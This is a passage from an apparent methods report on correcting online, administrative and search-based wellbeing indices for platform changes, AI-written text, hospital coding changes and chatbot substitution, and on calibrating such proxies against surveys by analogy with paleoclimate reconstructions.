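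Talaga and colleagues found stronger evidence by comparing the proportional change in reactions to news with the change for a reference series of 21 Facebook pages run by shops, sports leagues and other organisations outside the news. The two moved roughly in parallel before 2021. After that, reactions to news fell while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%, which makes a general loss of interest in Facebook an unlikely explanation.

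The reference series is less reliable for measuring the size of the effect. A feed has limited room, so the other pages may have gained attention because news lost it. Reactions to news fell to 22% of their earlier level, while reactions to the other pages rose to 178%. Dividing the first figure by the second would suggest a fall of 88%, which is too large if Meta's policy also caused the rise.

A change in how much news a feed shows can also alter a mood index. Suppose 30% of comments on news posts are angry, compared with 10% of comments on other posts. If news attracts 40% of all comments before the change and 15% afterwards, the share of angry comments drops from 18% to 13%, even though nobody has become calmer. Giving the two kinds of post fixed weights would remove this drop, but it would not correct for a change in which news stories the feed selects. If seeing less news really did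 make people calmer, the indicator should keep that effect on wellbeing.

### When researchers lose access

*The Pulse of Mood Online* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2024) tracked emotions in Los Angeles from January to August 2020 using 17 million tweets from 350,000 people. The researchers used one of Twitter's data services to collect every tweet that carried a location in the area. A shorter version of the study, *Measuring Online Emotional Reactions to Events* (2023), reports 54 shifts in emotional or moral language. The researchers matched 44 of these to events and counted the other ten as false alarms, but an analyst building a long-run index should also check whether the collection of tweets changed on those ten dates.

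When Twitter withdrew free access in 2023, a research group that relied on it for such a wellbeing index would have had to stop, pay or find other data. Other data would probably have caused a break in the index. For instance, Guo and colleagues also collected 12 million tweets from a million people by searching for words about abortion. That is about 12 tweets per person in a year, compared with 49 per person in seven months in Los Angeles. Switching an index from the Los Angeles kind of collection to the keyword search would change its subject matter and reduce the influence of the most prolific users. Averaging each person's posts before averaging across people would correct for the change in influence but not the change in subject matter.

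Posts collected as they appear include some that users or moderators later delete, while a search a year later finds only those that remain. If moderators delete abusive posts, the later collection will seem friendlier.

When an index has to move to a new platform, analysts can best estimate the break by collecting from both platforms for a time and comparing the results, as in a parallel run of two surveys. Because platforms can close their data at short notice, analysts should collect from more than one continuously. They can also score both platforms the same way, as *Naturalistic Online Language as a Marker of Depression* did when it applied the list of 241 phrases to posts on Bluesky and Reddit. But the same scoring method does not make the users comparable, and the gap between platforms can change when people move. Suppose some people are gloomier than the average user of platform A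 but more cheerful than the average user of platform B. If they move from A to B, both averages rise although nobody's mood has changed, and comparing the platforms may not reveal this.

### How much of the text AI writes

Estimates of AI's share of online text depend on whether they include old text. Visokay and colleagues' figure of 24% in August 2026 covers pages of any age, as does Pew Research Center's figure of one in ten in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026). Pew also found signs of AI in more than a third of the pages published after ChatGPT's release. That figure is more relevant to a mood index, which scores each month's new posts, but it is less certain because Pew reports that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random selection.

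The share of AI-generated text also differs greatly between platforms. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites estimates of about 2.5% for Reddit posts and roughly 40% for contributions to Medium and Quora. The Reddit figure covers January 2022 to July 2024, which includes almost a year before ChatGPT, so it probably understates the share in later years. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, cite an estimate that AI generated more than 40% of long LinkedIn posts.

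All these estimates rely on imperfect detectors. The one that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were probably false alarms. Detectors also miss some AI-written text. If f is the share of human texts that a detector wrongly flags and d is the share of AI texts that it catches, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

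For example, if a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts, correctly flags 80% of AI posts, and flags 20% of posts overall, the true AI share is (0.20 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or 24%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the rate of false alarms from pages archived before 2022 and the rate of missed AI text from labelled examples. They let both rates differ between languages and included the uncertainty about them in their margins of error.

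### A city around the weather station

Suppose that human posts have an average mood score of 0.10 and AI-written posts have an average of 0.30. If s is the share of posts that AI writes, the index is

0.10·(1 − s) + 0.30·s

As s rises from 0 to 30%, the index rises from 0.10 to 0.16, even though people's mood hasn't changed. An analyst who knows both s and the average score of AI posts can recover the original value: (0.16 − 0.30 × 0.30)/0.70 = 0.10. But if the analyst believes that s is only 20%, the corrected index is 0.125, which still includes about two fifths of the artificial rise.

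Deleting the posts that a detector flags is simpler but also leaves an error. With the detector from the previous example, about 8% of the remaining posts would still be AI-written, and the index would be 0.116. Deletion also removes the authors who rely most on AI, whose mood may differ from everyone else's. Many posts are written by a person and polished by AI, so their tone may still reflect how the author feels.

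The size and even the direction of this drift differ between platforms. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that petitions became more positive and less neutral after the platform added an AI writing tool. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier research, reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, while findings about positive and negative tone conflict. Wu and colleagues found that people's AI-assisted LinkedIn posts were slightly less positive than their other posts, by 0.4% of a standard deviation for each 0.1 on a scale of AI use from 0 to 1. At that rate, a rise of 0.3 in average AI use would lower an index of LinkedIn posts by only about 1% of a standard deviation. Analysts need to measure the drift separately on each platform, and on some it may be too small to matter.

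A similar drift occurs when a city grows around a weather station. The thermometer still measures the air beside it correctly, but that air becomes less typical of the region. Similarly, software may correctly score a post as cheerful even though the cheerfulness came from a chatbot. Both changes are gradual, so metadata cannot record a single date for either.

Climatologists can compare an urban station with rural ones. Text records could similarly be compared with posts by people who write without AI, but such posts are becoming harder to find. People who avoid AI may also dislike it more than others do, which would make them a poor reference for an index of attitudes towards AI. The designers of an indicator could instead ask a random sample of people each year to describe their lives aloud to an interviewer. This record would be small and expensive, but it would show roughly how far the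 online index had drifted.

### Following the same users

Following a fixed group of users removes the effect of new people joining a platform but not the drift from AI, because people in the group start using AI themselves. Wu and colleagues split the posting histories of 44,936 LinkedIn authors in half. For 6,616 of them, average AI use rose by at least 0.1 between the halves. These authors posted 10.7% more often in the second half, and their posts were 6.8% longer. Authors whose AI use barely changed posted 5.7% less often.

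People who take up AI would therefore count for more in an average across all posts. Averaging each person's posts first prevents this, but the AI's tone remains in their posts. However, the figures may overstate AI's effect on how often people post. Almost as many authors (6,314) had AI scores that fell by at least 0.1, which suggests that many of the changes in both directions were due to chance. These authors also posted 4.5% more often.

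Like a survey panel, a fixed group of users needs new members regularly, partly because people who still post after ten years are probably unusual. The analyst needs a period when both old and new members are tracked to separate a change in mood from a change in membership. Even with new members, the group leaves out people who never post.

### Replacing the classifier

The software that scores posts is also a measuring instrument, so changing it would cause a break in an index. Older indices often count words from a list of emotional terms, while newer ones use a language model as a classifier, which labels each post with the emotions it expresses. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on 850 tweets that five people had labelled. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the posts that express an emotion and wrongly includes few others. The average F1 score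 was 0.42 for their language model and 0.15 for the word list, out of a maximum of 1, so switching from the list to the model would improve an index despite the break.

Replacing one language model with another can do the same, and companies that offer models online regularly retire old versions. Suppose an old classifier catches 60% of sad posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others, while its replacement catches 80% and wrongly flags 2%.

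| Invented true share of sad posts | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 17.6% |

If the switch takes place when 10% of posts are sad, the break is less than one percentage point. But when the true share doubles, the old classifier records a rise of 5.5 points and the new one a rise of 7.8. Adding a constant cannot make the two series comparable, because the replacement has changed the sensitivity b. The formula for correcting AI detectors can, because it converts both classifiers' results into the true share, as long as analysts know the error rates.

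The simplest precaution is to freeze the classifier by saving a copy of a downloadable model, with its exact instructions and settings, and using it every year. This keeps the instrument the same, but the language still changes. A model from 2026 will not have been trained on the slang of 2036, so it may miss more and more of the sadness people express.

Analysts will therefore have to replace the classifier eventually, and should then rescore the whole archive with the new one. Scoring every year with both classifiers shows whether the difference between their results is constant or grows over time. Analysts can do this only if they still have the original posts, which platform rules or privacy laws may require them to delete. Rescoring doesn't guarantee a consistent series, because the new classifier may be more accurate on recent posts than on old ones.

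To check for this, analysts need a fixed set of hand-labelled texts from every period, so they can estimate each classifier's error rates in each period. The set has to be fairly large. If 10% of 850 tweets are sad, only 85 can be used to test how many sad tweets the classifier catches, and an estimate that it catches 60% of them would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Including more tweets that are likely to be sad would make this estimate more precise, provided the analyst accounts for the selection.

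Human labels are also imperfect. Guo and colleagues' five labellers agreed only moderately about emotions, scoring about 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Labellers in 2036 may also have different ideas of what counts as sad than those in 2026, so they should relabel some 2026 posts without knowing the earlier labels. Even perfect labels would describe only what a reader sees in a post, so analysts need surveys to find out how its author feels.

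## Correcting behavioural and administrative records

Hospitals, pharmacies, helplines and technology companies keep records of what people do. These records mostly don't depend on how people answer a survey question or present themselves online. But they count contacts with a service, not states of mind. For a need such as help with suicidal thoughts, the number of contacts that a service records is

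contacts(t) = N(t) · p(t) · k(t) · r(t)

Here N is the number of people with the need, p is the share of them who use the service, k is the average number of contacts per user, and r is the share of those contacts that staff record under the right heading. The analyst wants to know N. If the series is in logarithms, the other three factors together form the offset in the measurement equation, so a change in any of them can look like a change in distress.

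### Suicidal thoughts in New Jersey's hospitals

Changes in r can be very large. Corredor-Waldron and Currie (2023), in *To What Extent Are Trends in Teen Mental Health Driven by Changes in Reporting?*, examined hospital and emergency visits by 10- to 18-year-olds in New Jersey from 2008 to 2019. Visits with a suicide-related code, which covers suicidal thoughts, self-harm and suicide attempts, doubled in about a decade. They rose fastest after 2011 and after 2016, each time after a change in medical practice.

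The first change came in August 2011, when new federal guidelines recommended that doctors screen women and girls aged 12 and over for depression every year. Insurers had to cover the full cost from August 2012. Most screening questionnaires include a question about suicidal thoughts, so doctors probably found cases they would previously have missed.

The second was in coding. In October 2015, American hospitals adopted the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases. Under its initial instructions, they could not code suicidal thoughts alongside a main diagnosis of a mental disorder such as depression. The bodies in charge decided this was a mistake and, from October 2016, directed clinicians to record both. Hospitals had a financial reason to comply, because insurers often pay more for cases with additional diagnoses.

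| Visits per 10,000 teenagers | 2009–10 | 2014–15 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any suicide-related code | 36.4 | 50.3 | 75.6 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 23.2 | 37.0 | 61.9 |
| Other suicide-related codes | 13.2 | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Mood disorder as main diagnosis | 76.9 | 98.9 | 99.0 |
| Mood disorder, with suicidal thoughts as a further diagnosis | 13.0 | 20.4 | 31.9 |

Codes for suicidal thoughts account for almost all of the rise. Self-harm and attempts hardly changed, and suicides in the state showed no clear trend. The last two rows are the strongest evidence that recording changed. Teenagers came to hospital with mood disorders at the same rate in 2018–19 as in 2014–15, but the share of these visits with a code for suicidal thoughts rose from 21% to 32%.

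Corredor-Waldron and Currie also checked whether the groups most exposed to each change were the most affected. Before 2012, the share of visits with a code for suicidal thoughts was 0.22 percentage points higher among girls than among boys. By 2013, according to their regression table, the gap had grown by 0.47 points, as one would expect if doctors had started screening more girls. After 2016, hospitals with psychiatric units increased their use of the code faster than other hospitals did. Use of the code did not increase among uninsured patients, for whom extra codes bring the hospital little money, but this group was small.

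The study attributes much of the rise to screening and coding but gives no percentage. Its table allows a rough correction for the second period. If the share of mental-health patients with a further diagnosis of suicidal thoughts had stayed at its 2014–15 level, the overall rate in 2018–19 would have been about 58 per 10,000 instead of 75.6, and the rise since 2014–15 would have been 15% instead of 50%. This correction removes too much of the rise if those patients really had become more suicidal.

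Two details fit the coding explanation less well. First, if hospitals had obeyed the original ban, the combination of codes should have almost disappeared for a year, but it didn't. Hospitals that ignored the ban may not have responded promptly to its reversal either. Second, when the analysis counts only each teenager's first visit of the year, the 2017 jump among patients with mood disorders shrinks by more than half and could be due to chance, though a clear rise remains by 2018.

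### A national estimate and a reply

New Jersey has strict gun laws and one of the lowest teenage suicide rates in the country, so its flat trend in suicides may not hold elsewhere. *What Can Trends in Emergency Department Visits Tell Us About Child Mental Health?* (Choi, Corredor-Waldron and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with national data on 10- to 19-year-olds from 2006 to 2021. Emergency visits with a code for suicidal thoughts rose by 459%, visits for self-harm by 71% and suicides by 66%. Visits for suicidal thoughts or self-harm combined rose by 233%, and most of that increase came from suicidal thoughts, the measure that is easiest to reclassify.

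Even the figure for self-harm needs a correction. Under the new classification, staff had to decide whether an injury was deliberate, so some injuries that they would once have left as "undetermined" were recorded as self-harm. Choi and colleagues estimate that without this change the rise would have been about 50%. They also found that diagnoses of anxiety and mood disorders doubled, while visits with any mental-health diagnosis, a broader category and so less sensitive to relabelling, rose by only 37%. This suggests that doctors had relabelled many existing cases.

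They conclude that the true deterioration was probably between 30% and 50%. This range may be a little low, since suicides rose by more and are the hardest of these outcomes to reclassify. However, suicides also depend on access to guns and other factors that may not affect distress in general.

Zach Rausch, who argues that smartphones and social media caused a real crisis, replied to the New Jersey study in After Babel's *The Girls Are Not Alright*. He points out that hospital admissions for self-harm among American girls aged 10 to 14 rose by 518% after 2007–08, and that a doctor has to approve an admission. He adds that self-harm rose before the new codes arrived, rose among girls but not older women, and also rose in Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

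The international comparison is his best argument, because American insurance rules cannot have affected British hospitals. His other points are weaker. The screening guidelines applied to girls from age 12, so they would produce a rise among girls. His series for the youngest girls has no admissions data for 2009 to 2012, so it cannot show when the rise began. More importantly, his evidence is mainly about self-harm, while the New Jersey rise was in codes for suicidal thoughts. Self-harm among American girls probably did increase, but the codes for suicidal thoughts greatly exaggerated the trend.

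### Prescriptions, helplines and diaries

Prescription records have similar problems. Choi and colleagues note that the national pharmacy data include the patient's age, sex and postal area but not the reason for the prescription. A rise in antidepressant prescriptions could therefore mean more depression, better access to treatment or more use of the drugs for other conditions. Changes in insurance coverage can also affect the number of prescriptions recorded. Corredor-Waldron and Currie cite a finding that antidepressant prescriptions paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, rose by 34% in states that expanded the programme.

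A helpline's count of answered calls depends on its staffing. If all its lines are busy, distress can double without changing the count, and hiring more staff will raise the count even if distress stays the same. Analysts should therefore collect attempted calls, abandoned calls and opening hours as well.

Time-use diaries, in which people list what they did during a day, are a partial exception among these records because they rely on what people report. However, describing activities is easier than judging one's own wellbeing. The main weakness of the diaries is the list of categories that coders use. An hour spent talking to a chatbot about a divorce could count as computer use, socialising or health care, and adding a category for chatbots would reduce the time recorded under all three.

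### When people ask a chatbot instead

AI changes p, the share of people who use each service. Someone who once searched for symptoms or rang a helpline may now ask a chatbot, so searches can fall without any drop in distress. A similar shift happened before chatbots. *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms* found that American searches for cough, sore throat and stomach pain rose two- to fivefold between 2004 and 2019, while doctor visits for them fell or stayed the same. People may have found enough reassurance online to skip the appointment, although the study could not rule out other causes.

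The best recent evidence on how ChatGPT use affects web searching is *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026), which tracked the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. Among 1,008 households that started using ChatGPT regularly, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about four weeks and then declined. After 20 to 30 weeks, they had fallen by about 39% of their earlier average, relative to households that had not yet started. The households chose when to start, so something else in their lives may have caused part of the fall.

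A second change came in February 2025, when OpenAI chose to open ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts. Shi and colleagues found no detectable overall effect on conventional searching among existing users, but households that had previously searched little cut their searches by 36%. Substitution is therefore uneven, and a single national correction factor would be wrong for many groups.

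Industry figures disagree on whether Google searches per person are rising or falling. Seoteric's *Google searches per U.S. user fell nearly 20% YoY* reports that the data firm Datos recorded that drop on desktop computers in late 2025. RealityMine's *AI-powered search* reports that monthly Google searches per person in the company's own American panel have risen by 37% since May 2025. Differences in the panels or the devices they cover may explain the gap.

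The terms people search for can also change while total search volume stays stable. SEO-Day's *1M keywords* (2026) describes a study of more than a million popular search terms, in which terms with falling volume accounted for about 29% of the total and growth elsewhere nearly offset the loss. An index built on a fixed list of terms could therefore decline even if people searched as much as before.

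The sensitivity of search records seems to be changing too. *Rising LLM Use Undermines Search-Based Indicators of Respiratory Hospitalizations* (Xu, Du and Gardner, 2026) found that as chatbot use rose across American states, Google searches for symptoms became less useful for predicting hospital admissions. Search indicators such as Google Flu Trends had failed before chatbots, but chatbot use is a new reason for them to fail.

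Page views can fall even when people keep searching. Google now shows AI-written summaries above many results, and *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that they reduce visits from search to English Wikipedia by about 100 million a month. In a July 2025 survey cited in EMARKETER's *AI Overviews stumble on some health queries*, 65% of people who search for medical symptoms had seen such answers.

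Not every channel has lost users. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in its main period, although earlier studies found larger falls on other sites and in Reddit's advice communities. Many people use several channels for the same problem. In one American survey described in *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews*, about a third of adults had asked a chatbot about health, and 62% of them still usually went to a search engine first. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* reports that 42% of users looked for more information elsewhere after getting a chatbot's answer, and 40% consulted a health-care provider. Chatbot use can therefore increase the count of searches or appointments as well as reduce it.

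### What company logs count

Usage logs are the obvious way to find the questions that have moved to chatbots. OpenAI's published Signals series covers individual plans, according to the company's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). People who switch to an employer's account would therefore drop out of the series.

Much of the published data consists of shares, which can mislead. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%. If total requests have grown by more than 62% since July 2024, people now make more writing requests than they did then, even though writing's share has fallen.

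New products and new users also change the mix of messages. 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's data, says that images and other media reached 7.8% of messages after OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, and that the share of messages sent by people aged 35 and over rose 5 percentage points in a year. Health questions may show a similar break. OpenAI announced a separate space for them in January 2026. According to its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), it began letting American users connect their medical records in July. Both changes could encourage people to ask more about their health even if they feel no different.

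An independent record can help check the company's figures. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 Americans shared a year of their ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026. About one in ten conversations was mainly about health, rising to one in eight around 5 and 6 am. The participants volunteered, so they may differ from other users, and a language model sorted the conversations by subject. The health category is also too broad to measure distress, since it includes questions about sore throats.

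### How to correct the records

Correction starts with a log of every change in rules, codes, payments, opening hours and products. Delphi's *Google Symptoms*, the documentation for a series of symptom searches, is a good model. It lists new signals and repaired gaps by date and records that the series has not been updated since November 2025. As with Facebook's policy announcements, a close match between the dates of a change and a break is weak evidence that the change caused the break, since Choi and colleagues list a potentially important change in almost every year from 2007 to 2016. Analysts should predict which groups each change would affect and check whether the break appears only in those groups.

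When coding rules change, trained coders can apply both the old and the new rules to the same random sample of old records. Suppose they find suicidal thoughts in 200 of 2,000 records under the old rules and in 300 under the new ones. If samples from other years give a similar ratio, the analyst would multiply the old counts by 1.5. The same method works for time-use diaries if the original descriptions survive. It cannot correct for a change in screening, because old notes do not include answers to screening questions introduced later.

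The next step is to compare the corrected series with outcomes that are harder to reclassify, such as deaths and hospital admissions for serious injuries. Deaths are rare, which makes changes in their rate hard to detect. At New Jersey's 2014 rate of 2.9 suicides per 100,000 people aged 10 to 18, a population of one million would have about 29 a year. That number would have a standard deviation of about 5 from chance alone, so a real rise of a fifth in one year could easily go unnoticed.

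Finally, the analyst has to count a need across all the channels where it may appear. The table below describes an invented town. Its first three rows come from service records, with each person counted once per channel. The average number of channels and the share who sought help come from a random survey.

| Invented town, per month | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who searched the web for help | 500 | 400 |
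| People who rang a helpline | 100 | 80 |
| People who asked a chatbot | 60 | 345 |
| Total across channels | 660 | 825 |
| Average channels per person seeking help | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| People who sought help | 600 | 660 |
| Share of distressed people who sought help | 50% | 55% |
| People in distress | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Searches and calls both fell by 20%, which looks like an improvement. Adding the chatbot gives a rise of 25%, but this counts people who used two channels twice. Dividing each total by the average number of channels leaves a rise of 10% in people seeking help. Even that is not a rise in distress, because chatbots made it easier to ask and some people who would once have told nobody now appear in the records. Dividing by the share who sought help shows that distress stayed the same. (Whether the chatbot's answers did them any good is a separate question, which takes experiments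 to answer.)

The last correction is the hardest to make precisely. A survey would need nearly 1,600 distressed respondents each year to have the same 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 55% in the share seeking help. Companies would also have to publish how many people ask about distress, because a share of messages is not enough to fill in the chatbot row.

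## Calibrating proxies against surveys

Even a corrected index of posts or searches does not measure wellbeing in survey units. An analyst has to calibrate the index against survey answers, by estimating the sensitivity b in the measurement equation, before saying that a four-point fall in a mood index means a fall of 0.4 on the Cantril ladder. A calibrated index could track wellbeing between annual surveys or fill in years that have none.

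### Fitting tree rings to thermometers

The National Research Council's *Surface Temperature Reconstructions for the Last 2,000 Years* (2006) describes the usual steps for calibrating tree rings and other temperature proxies. Analysts split the years with thermometer readings into a calibration period and a verification period. They fit a line relating ring width to temperature in the calibration period. They then use it to predict temperatures in the verification period from the rings alone, and compare the predictions with the thermometer readings. If the match is good enough, they use the line to estimate temperatures in earlier centuries.

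An analyst could do the same with text. For example, they might fit a mood index to a country's yearly ladder scores from 2010 to 2018, test it on the scores from 2019 onwards, and then use it to estimate wellbeing in the months between surveys.

The method assumes that the relationship is linear and that it stays the same over time (stationarity). Analysts can check both assumptions in the verification period, but only for the range of values that occurred in it. Predictions become less certain as the proxy moves further outside its calibration range. For an index of posts, stationarity is the more doubtful assumption, because people began writing with AI during the same years in which the index is supposed to detect AI's effects.

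### Why the usual fit shrinks real change

There are two ways to fit the line. Direct calibration predicts the survey from the proxy:

survey = c + β·proxy + error

Inverse calibration predicts the proxy from the survey, and then solves the equation for the survey:

proxy = a + b·survey + noise

estimated survey = (proxy − a) / b

If r is the correlation between the two in the calibration period, and s(S) and s(P) are the standard deviations of the survey and the proxy, the slopes are

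β = r·s(S)/s(P) and b = r·s(P)/s(S)

Suppose that true wellbeing changes by Δ, so the proxy changes by b·Δ on average. Direct calibration multiplies the proxy's change by β, and because β·b = r², it recovers only r²·Δ. Inverse calibration divides the proxy's change by b and recovers all of Δ.

The shrinkage comes from noise in the proxy. Direct calibration minimizes squared prediction error, and when much of the proxy's movement is noise, predictions close to the calibration-period average have the smallest squared error.

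In a hypothetical country, yearly ladder scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 rungs, a mood index has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The index therefore moves by 10 points on average for each rung of the ladder. If true life evaluation falls by 0.40 rungs, the index falls by 4 points on average.

| Invented example, in rungs of the ladder | Direct calibration | Inverse calibration |
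|---|---|---|
| Change for each point of the index | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Average estimate of a fall of 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation of the noise, one year | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Standard deviation of the noise, ten-year average | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The inverse estimate has four times as much noise as the direct estimate. Its typical error for a single year is 0.35, slightly worse than the direct estimate's 0.31, even though the direct estimate misses three quarters of the fall. If the noise is unrelated from year to year, averaging over ten years reduces it but leaves the direct estimate's shrinkage unchanged. The typical error is then 0.11 for the inverse estimate and still 0.30 for the direct one.

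The choice therefore depends on what the estimate is for. The National Research Council points out that direct calibration has the smallest squared error, and that methods which restore the lost variation are somewhat less accurate. This holds for years that resemble the calibration period, so direct calibration is suitable for filling a gap between two ordinary surveys. If AI shifts wellbeing to a new level and keeps it there, the inverse fit is better for measuring the size of the change.

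Inverse calibration, however, treats the survey as exact. Sampling error in the survey makes the estimate of b too small, which exaggerates every change. With an annual sample of 1,000, the survey average has a standard error of about 0.06 on the ladder. If a country's true average varies from year to year with a standard deviation of only 0.1, inverse calibration would overstate changes by about 40%. Pooling several surveys or years would reduce this error.

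Ammann, Genton and Li (2010), in *Correcting for signal attenuation from noisy proxy data in climate reconstructions*, keep the direct fit but correct its slope:

corrected β = β × s(P)² / (s(P)² − s(U)²)

Here s(U)² is the variance of the proxy's noise. In the invented example, the index has a variance of 16, of which 12 is noise, so the correction multiplies β by 4 and gives 0.10, the same as the inverse fit. In practice the noise variance is hard to estimate. Ammann and colleagues choose the value that works best when they fit the line to four fifths of the calibration period and test it on the remaining fifth. They say that removing the shrinkage unavoidably makes the corrected estimates noisier.

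### Lost variation in simulated climates

Climatologists can't check a temperature estimate for the year 1400 against a thermometer, so they test their methods on climate simulations, in which they know the true temperature everywhere. As *Statistical paleoclimate reconstructions via Markov random fields* (2013) explains, they add random noise to the simulated temperatures at places that have real proxies, then try to reconstruct the simulated climate from these pseudoproxies.

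In 2004 von Storch and colleagues used this approach to test regression methods, including one that Mann and colleagues had used for a well-known 1998 reconstruction. The reconstructions varied less than the simulated temperatures, and the loss of variability grew as the pseudoproxies became noisier. Critics objected that von Storch's group had removed the long-term trend before fitting. In its reply, *Response to Comment on "Reconstructing Past Climate from Noisy Data"*, the group repeated the test using two climate models and two kinds of noise, with and without the trend. The method understated slow temperature changes every time. The National Research Council considered such a loss of variability unsurprising, since it follows from how regression works.

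The corrections restore the lost variation, at least in simulations. Ammann and colleagues calibrated simulated temperatures from twelve places over 1900–1999. The ordinary fit clearly understated earlier changes, while the corrected fit was nearly unbiased.

With real proxies, the choice of method also changes the reconstructed history. Christiansen and Ljungqvist (2012), in *The extra-tropical Northern Hemisphere temperature in the last two millennia*, used the inverse fit because trees respond to temperature, not the other way round. They considered 91 proxies, kept the 47 that correlated significantly and positively with local temperature, and averaged the results. They estimated that the coldest part of the Little Ice Age, around 1580–1720, was about 1.0 °C colder than the 1880–1960 average. Most earlier reconstructions had shown a milder cold period that fell outside the new estimate's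 95% range.

Researchers still disagree about the size of slow changes in past temperature. *Progress and uncertainties in global and hemispheric temperature reconstructions* (Anchukaitis and Smerdon, 2022) describes an experiment in which 15 research groups each built a reconstruction from the same tree-ring data. The groups made different but reasonable choices, and their results differed in average level, variability and even the trend over the twentieth century. Nearly all published reconstructions nevertheless show that the late twentieth century was warmer than any other time in the past thousand years. A calibrated wellbeing index would probably also be more reliable about the direction of a large change than about its size.

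A method that succeeds on pseudoproxies may still do worse on real proxies. *Top-of-atmosphere radiation over the last millennium reconstructed from proxies* (2025) treats its pseudoproxy results as an upper limit on how well the method can work. *Ambiguity of large scale temperature reconstructions from artificial tree growth* (2012) made the test harder by simulating tree growth, which depends on more than temperature. Simple regression methods then gave unsatisfactory results, partly because the link between growth and temperature in the calibration period might not be typical of the whole millennium.

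### Scoring a proxy on withheld years

Climatologists use two scores to judge predictions in the verification period. Both compare the proxy's mean squared error (MSE) with that of a constant guess:

RE = 1 − MSE(proxy) / MSE(calibration average)

CE = 1 − MSE(proxy) / MSE(verification average)

RE stands for reduction of error and CE for coefficient of efficiency. A score of 1 means the proxy's predictions were perfect, 0 means they were no better than predicting a constant, and a negative score means they were worse. It is harder to score well on CE because its constant is the average of the withheld years, which nobody could have known in advance.

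Suppose that a country's average ladder score was 7.0 in the calibration period, and that the analyst withheld the following four years.

| Invented year | Survey | Estimate from proxy | Squared error of proxy | Squared error of 7.0 | Squared error of 6.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.0225 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
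| 4 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| Sum | | | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

RE is 1 − 0.04/0.54, or 0.93, while CE is 1 − 0.04/0.05, or 0.20. The proxy correctly showed that wellbeing had fallen to a lower level, but it tracked the later ups and downs poorly. Reporting only RE would make the proxy look much better than it is. Even the correct result is weak evidence, because it rests on a single change of level, and any index that happened to fall at the same time would also get a high RE.

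A high correlation in the verification period is not enough either, because correlation ignores errors in level and scale. The National Research Council gives an example of a reconstruction that correlates perfectly with the true temperatures but has a CE of −18.9. A mood index that captured every change in wellbeing at a quarter of its size would still correlate perfectly with wellbeing.

The largest obstacle is the shortage of withheld years. Mann and colleagues had 45 years of verification data, but the National Research Council calculates that these amount to only about nine independent observations of changes lasting a decade or more. By the same formula, ten withheld years of ladder scores would amount to two, too few for any statistical method to show that an index follows slow changes in wellbeing.

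### Series that match by accident

Two series that both rise steadily will be highly correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. If a straight trend accounts for 80% of the variance of each and the rest is unrelated noise, their correlation is about 0.8. Many online series rose for most of the past twenty years because more people were online, so an analyst who searches thousands of words or search terms will find many that correlate with any survey question whose answers also show a trend.

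Smoothing has a similar effect because it leaves few independent values. Christiansen and Ljungqvist considered a proxy with roughly one value per decade, based on sediment from Sugan Lake in China. Its correlation with local temperature was −0.83 for 1880–1960, but +0.73 when they extended the period to 1995. Either correlation alone would look like strong evidence.

McShane and Wyner raised this problem for climate research in *A statistical analysis of multiple temperature proxies* (2011). They generated random series with autocorrelation and found that in some tests these predicted withheld temperatures as well as real proxies did. They used the Lasso, a regression method that gives most predictors in a large set no weight. In a reply, *Spurious predictions with random time series* (2011), Tingley argued that this result was due to the Lasso. In his simulations, the Lasso did worse than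 averaging all the proxies and fitting a line to the average.

McShane and Wyner replied in their *Rejoinder* (2011) that his simulation made averaging unrealistically effective. Each of his 1,138 artificial proxies was the true temperature plus independent noise, so averaging them removed nearly all the noise. When they made the simulation slightly more realistic, the Lasso could be more than five times as accurate as averaging. The exchange did not settle how well real proxies can be used to estimate past temperatures, but random series are a useful benchmark for any proxy. If a mood index predicts withheld ladder scores no better than random series with the same autocorrelation, its correlation with the survey is little reason to trust it.

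If the analyst withholds years from the middle of the series, a proxy can do well by interpolating between the values on either side. Withholding the last years is a better test for an indicator that has to continue into the future.

Another check is to remove the trends, or compare year-to-year changes, and see whether the two series still move together. This can be too strict, because a mood index might follow a large change over twenty years even if it is too noisy to follow small yearly ones. The National Research Council therefore recommends using what researchers know about the proxy to decide whether to keep the trend. For an index of posts, this would require evidence from elsewhere that people's posts become gloomier when their wellbeing falls.

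### Trees that stopped following the temperature

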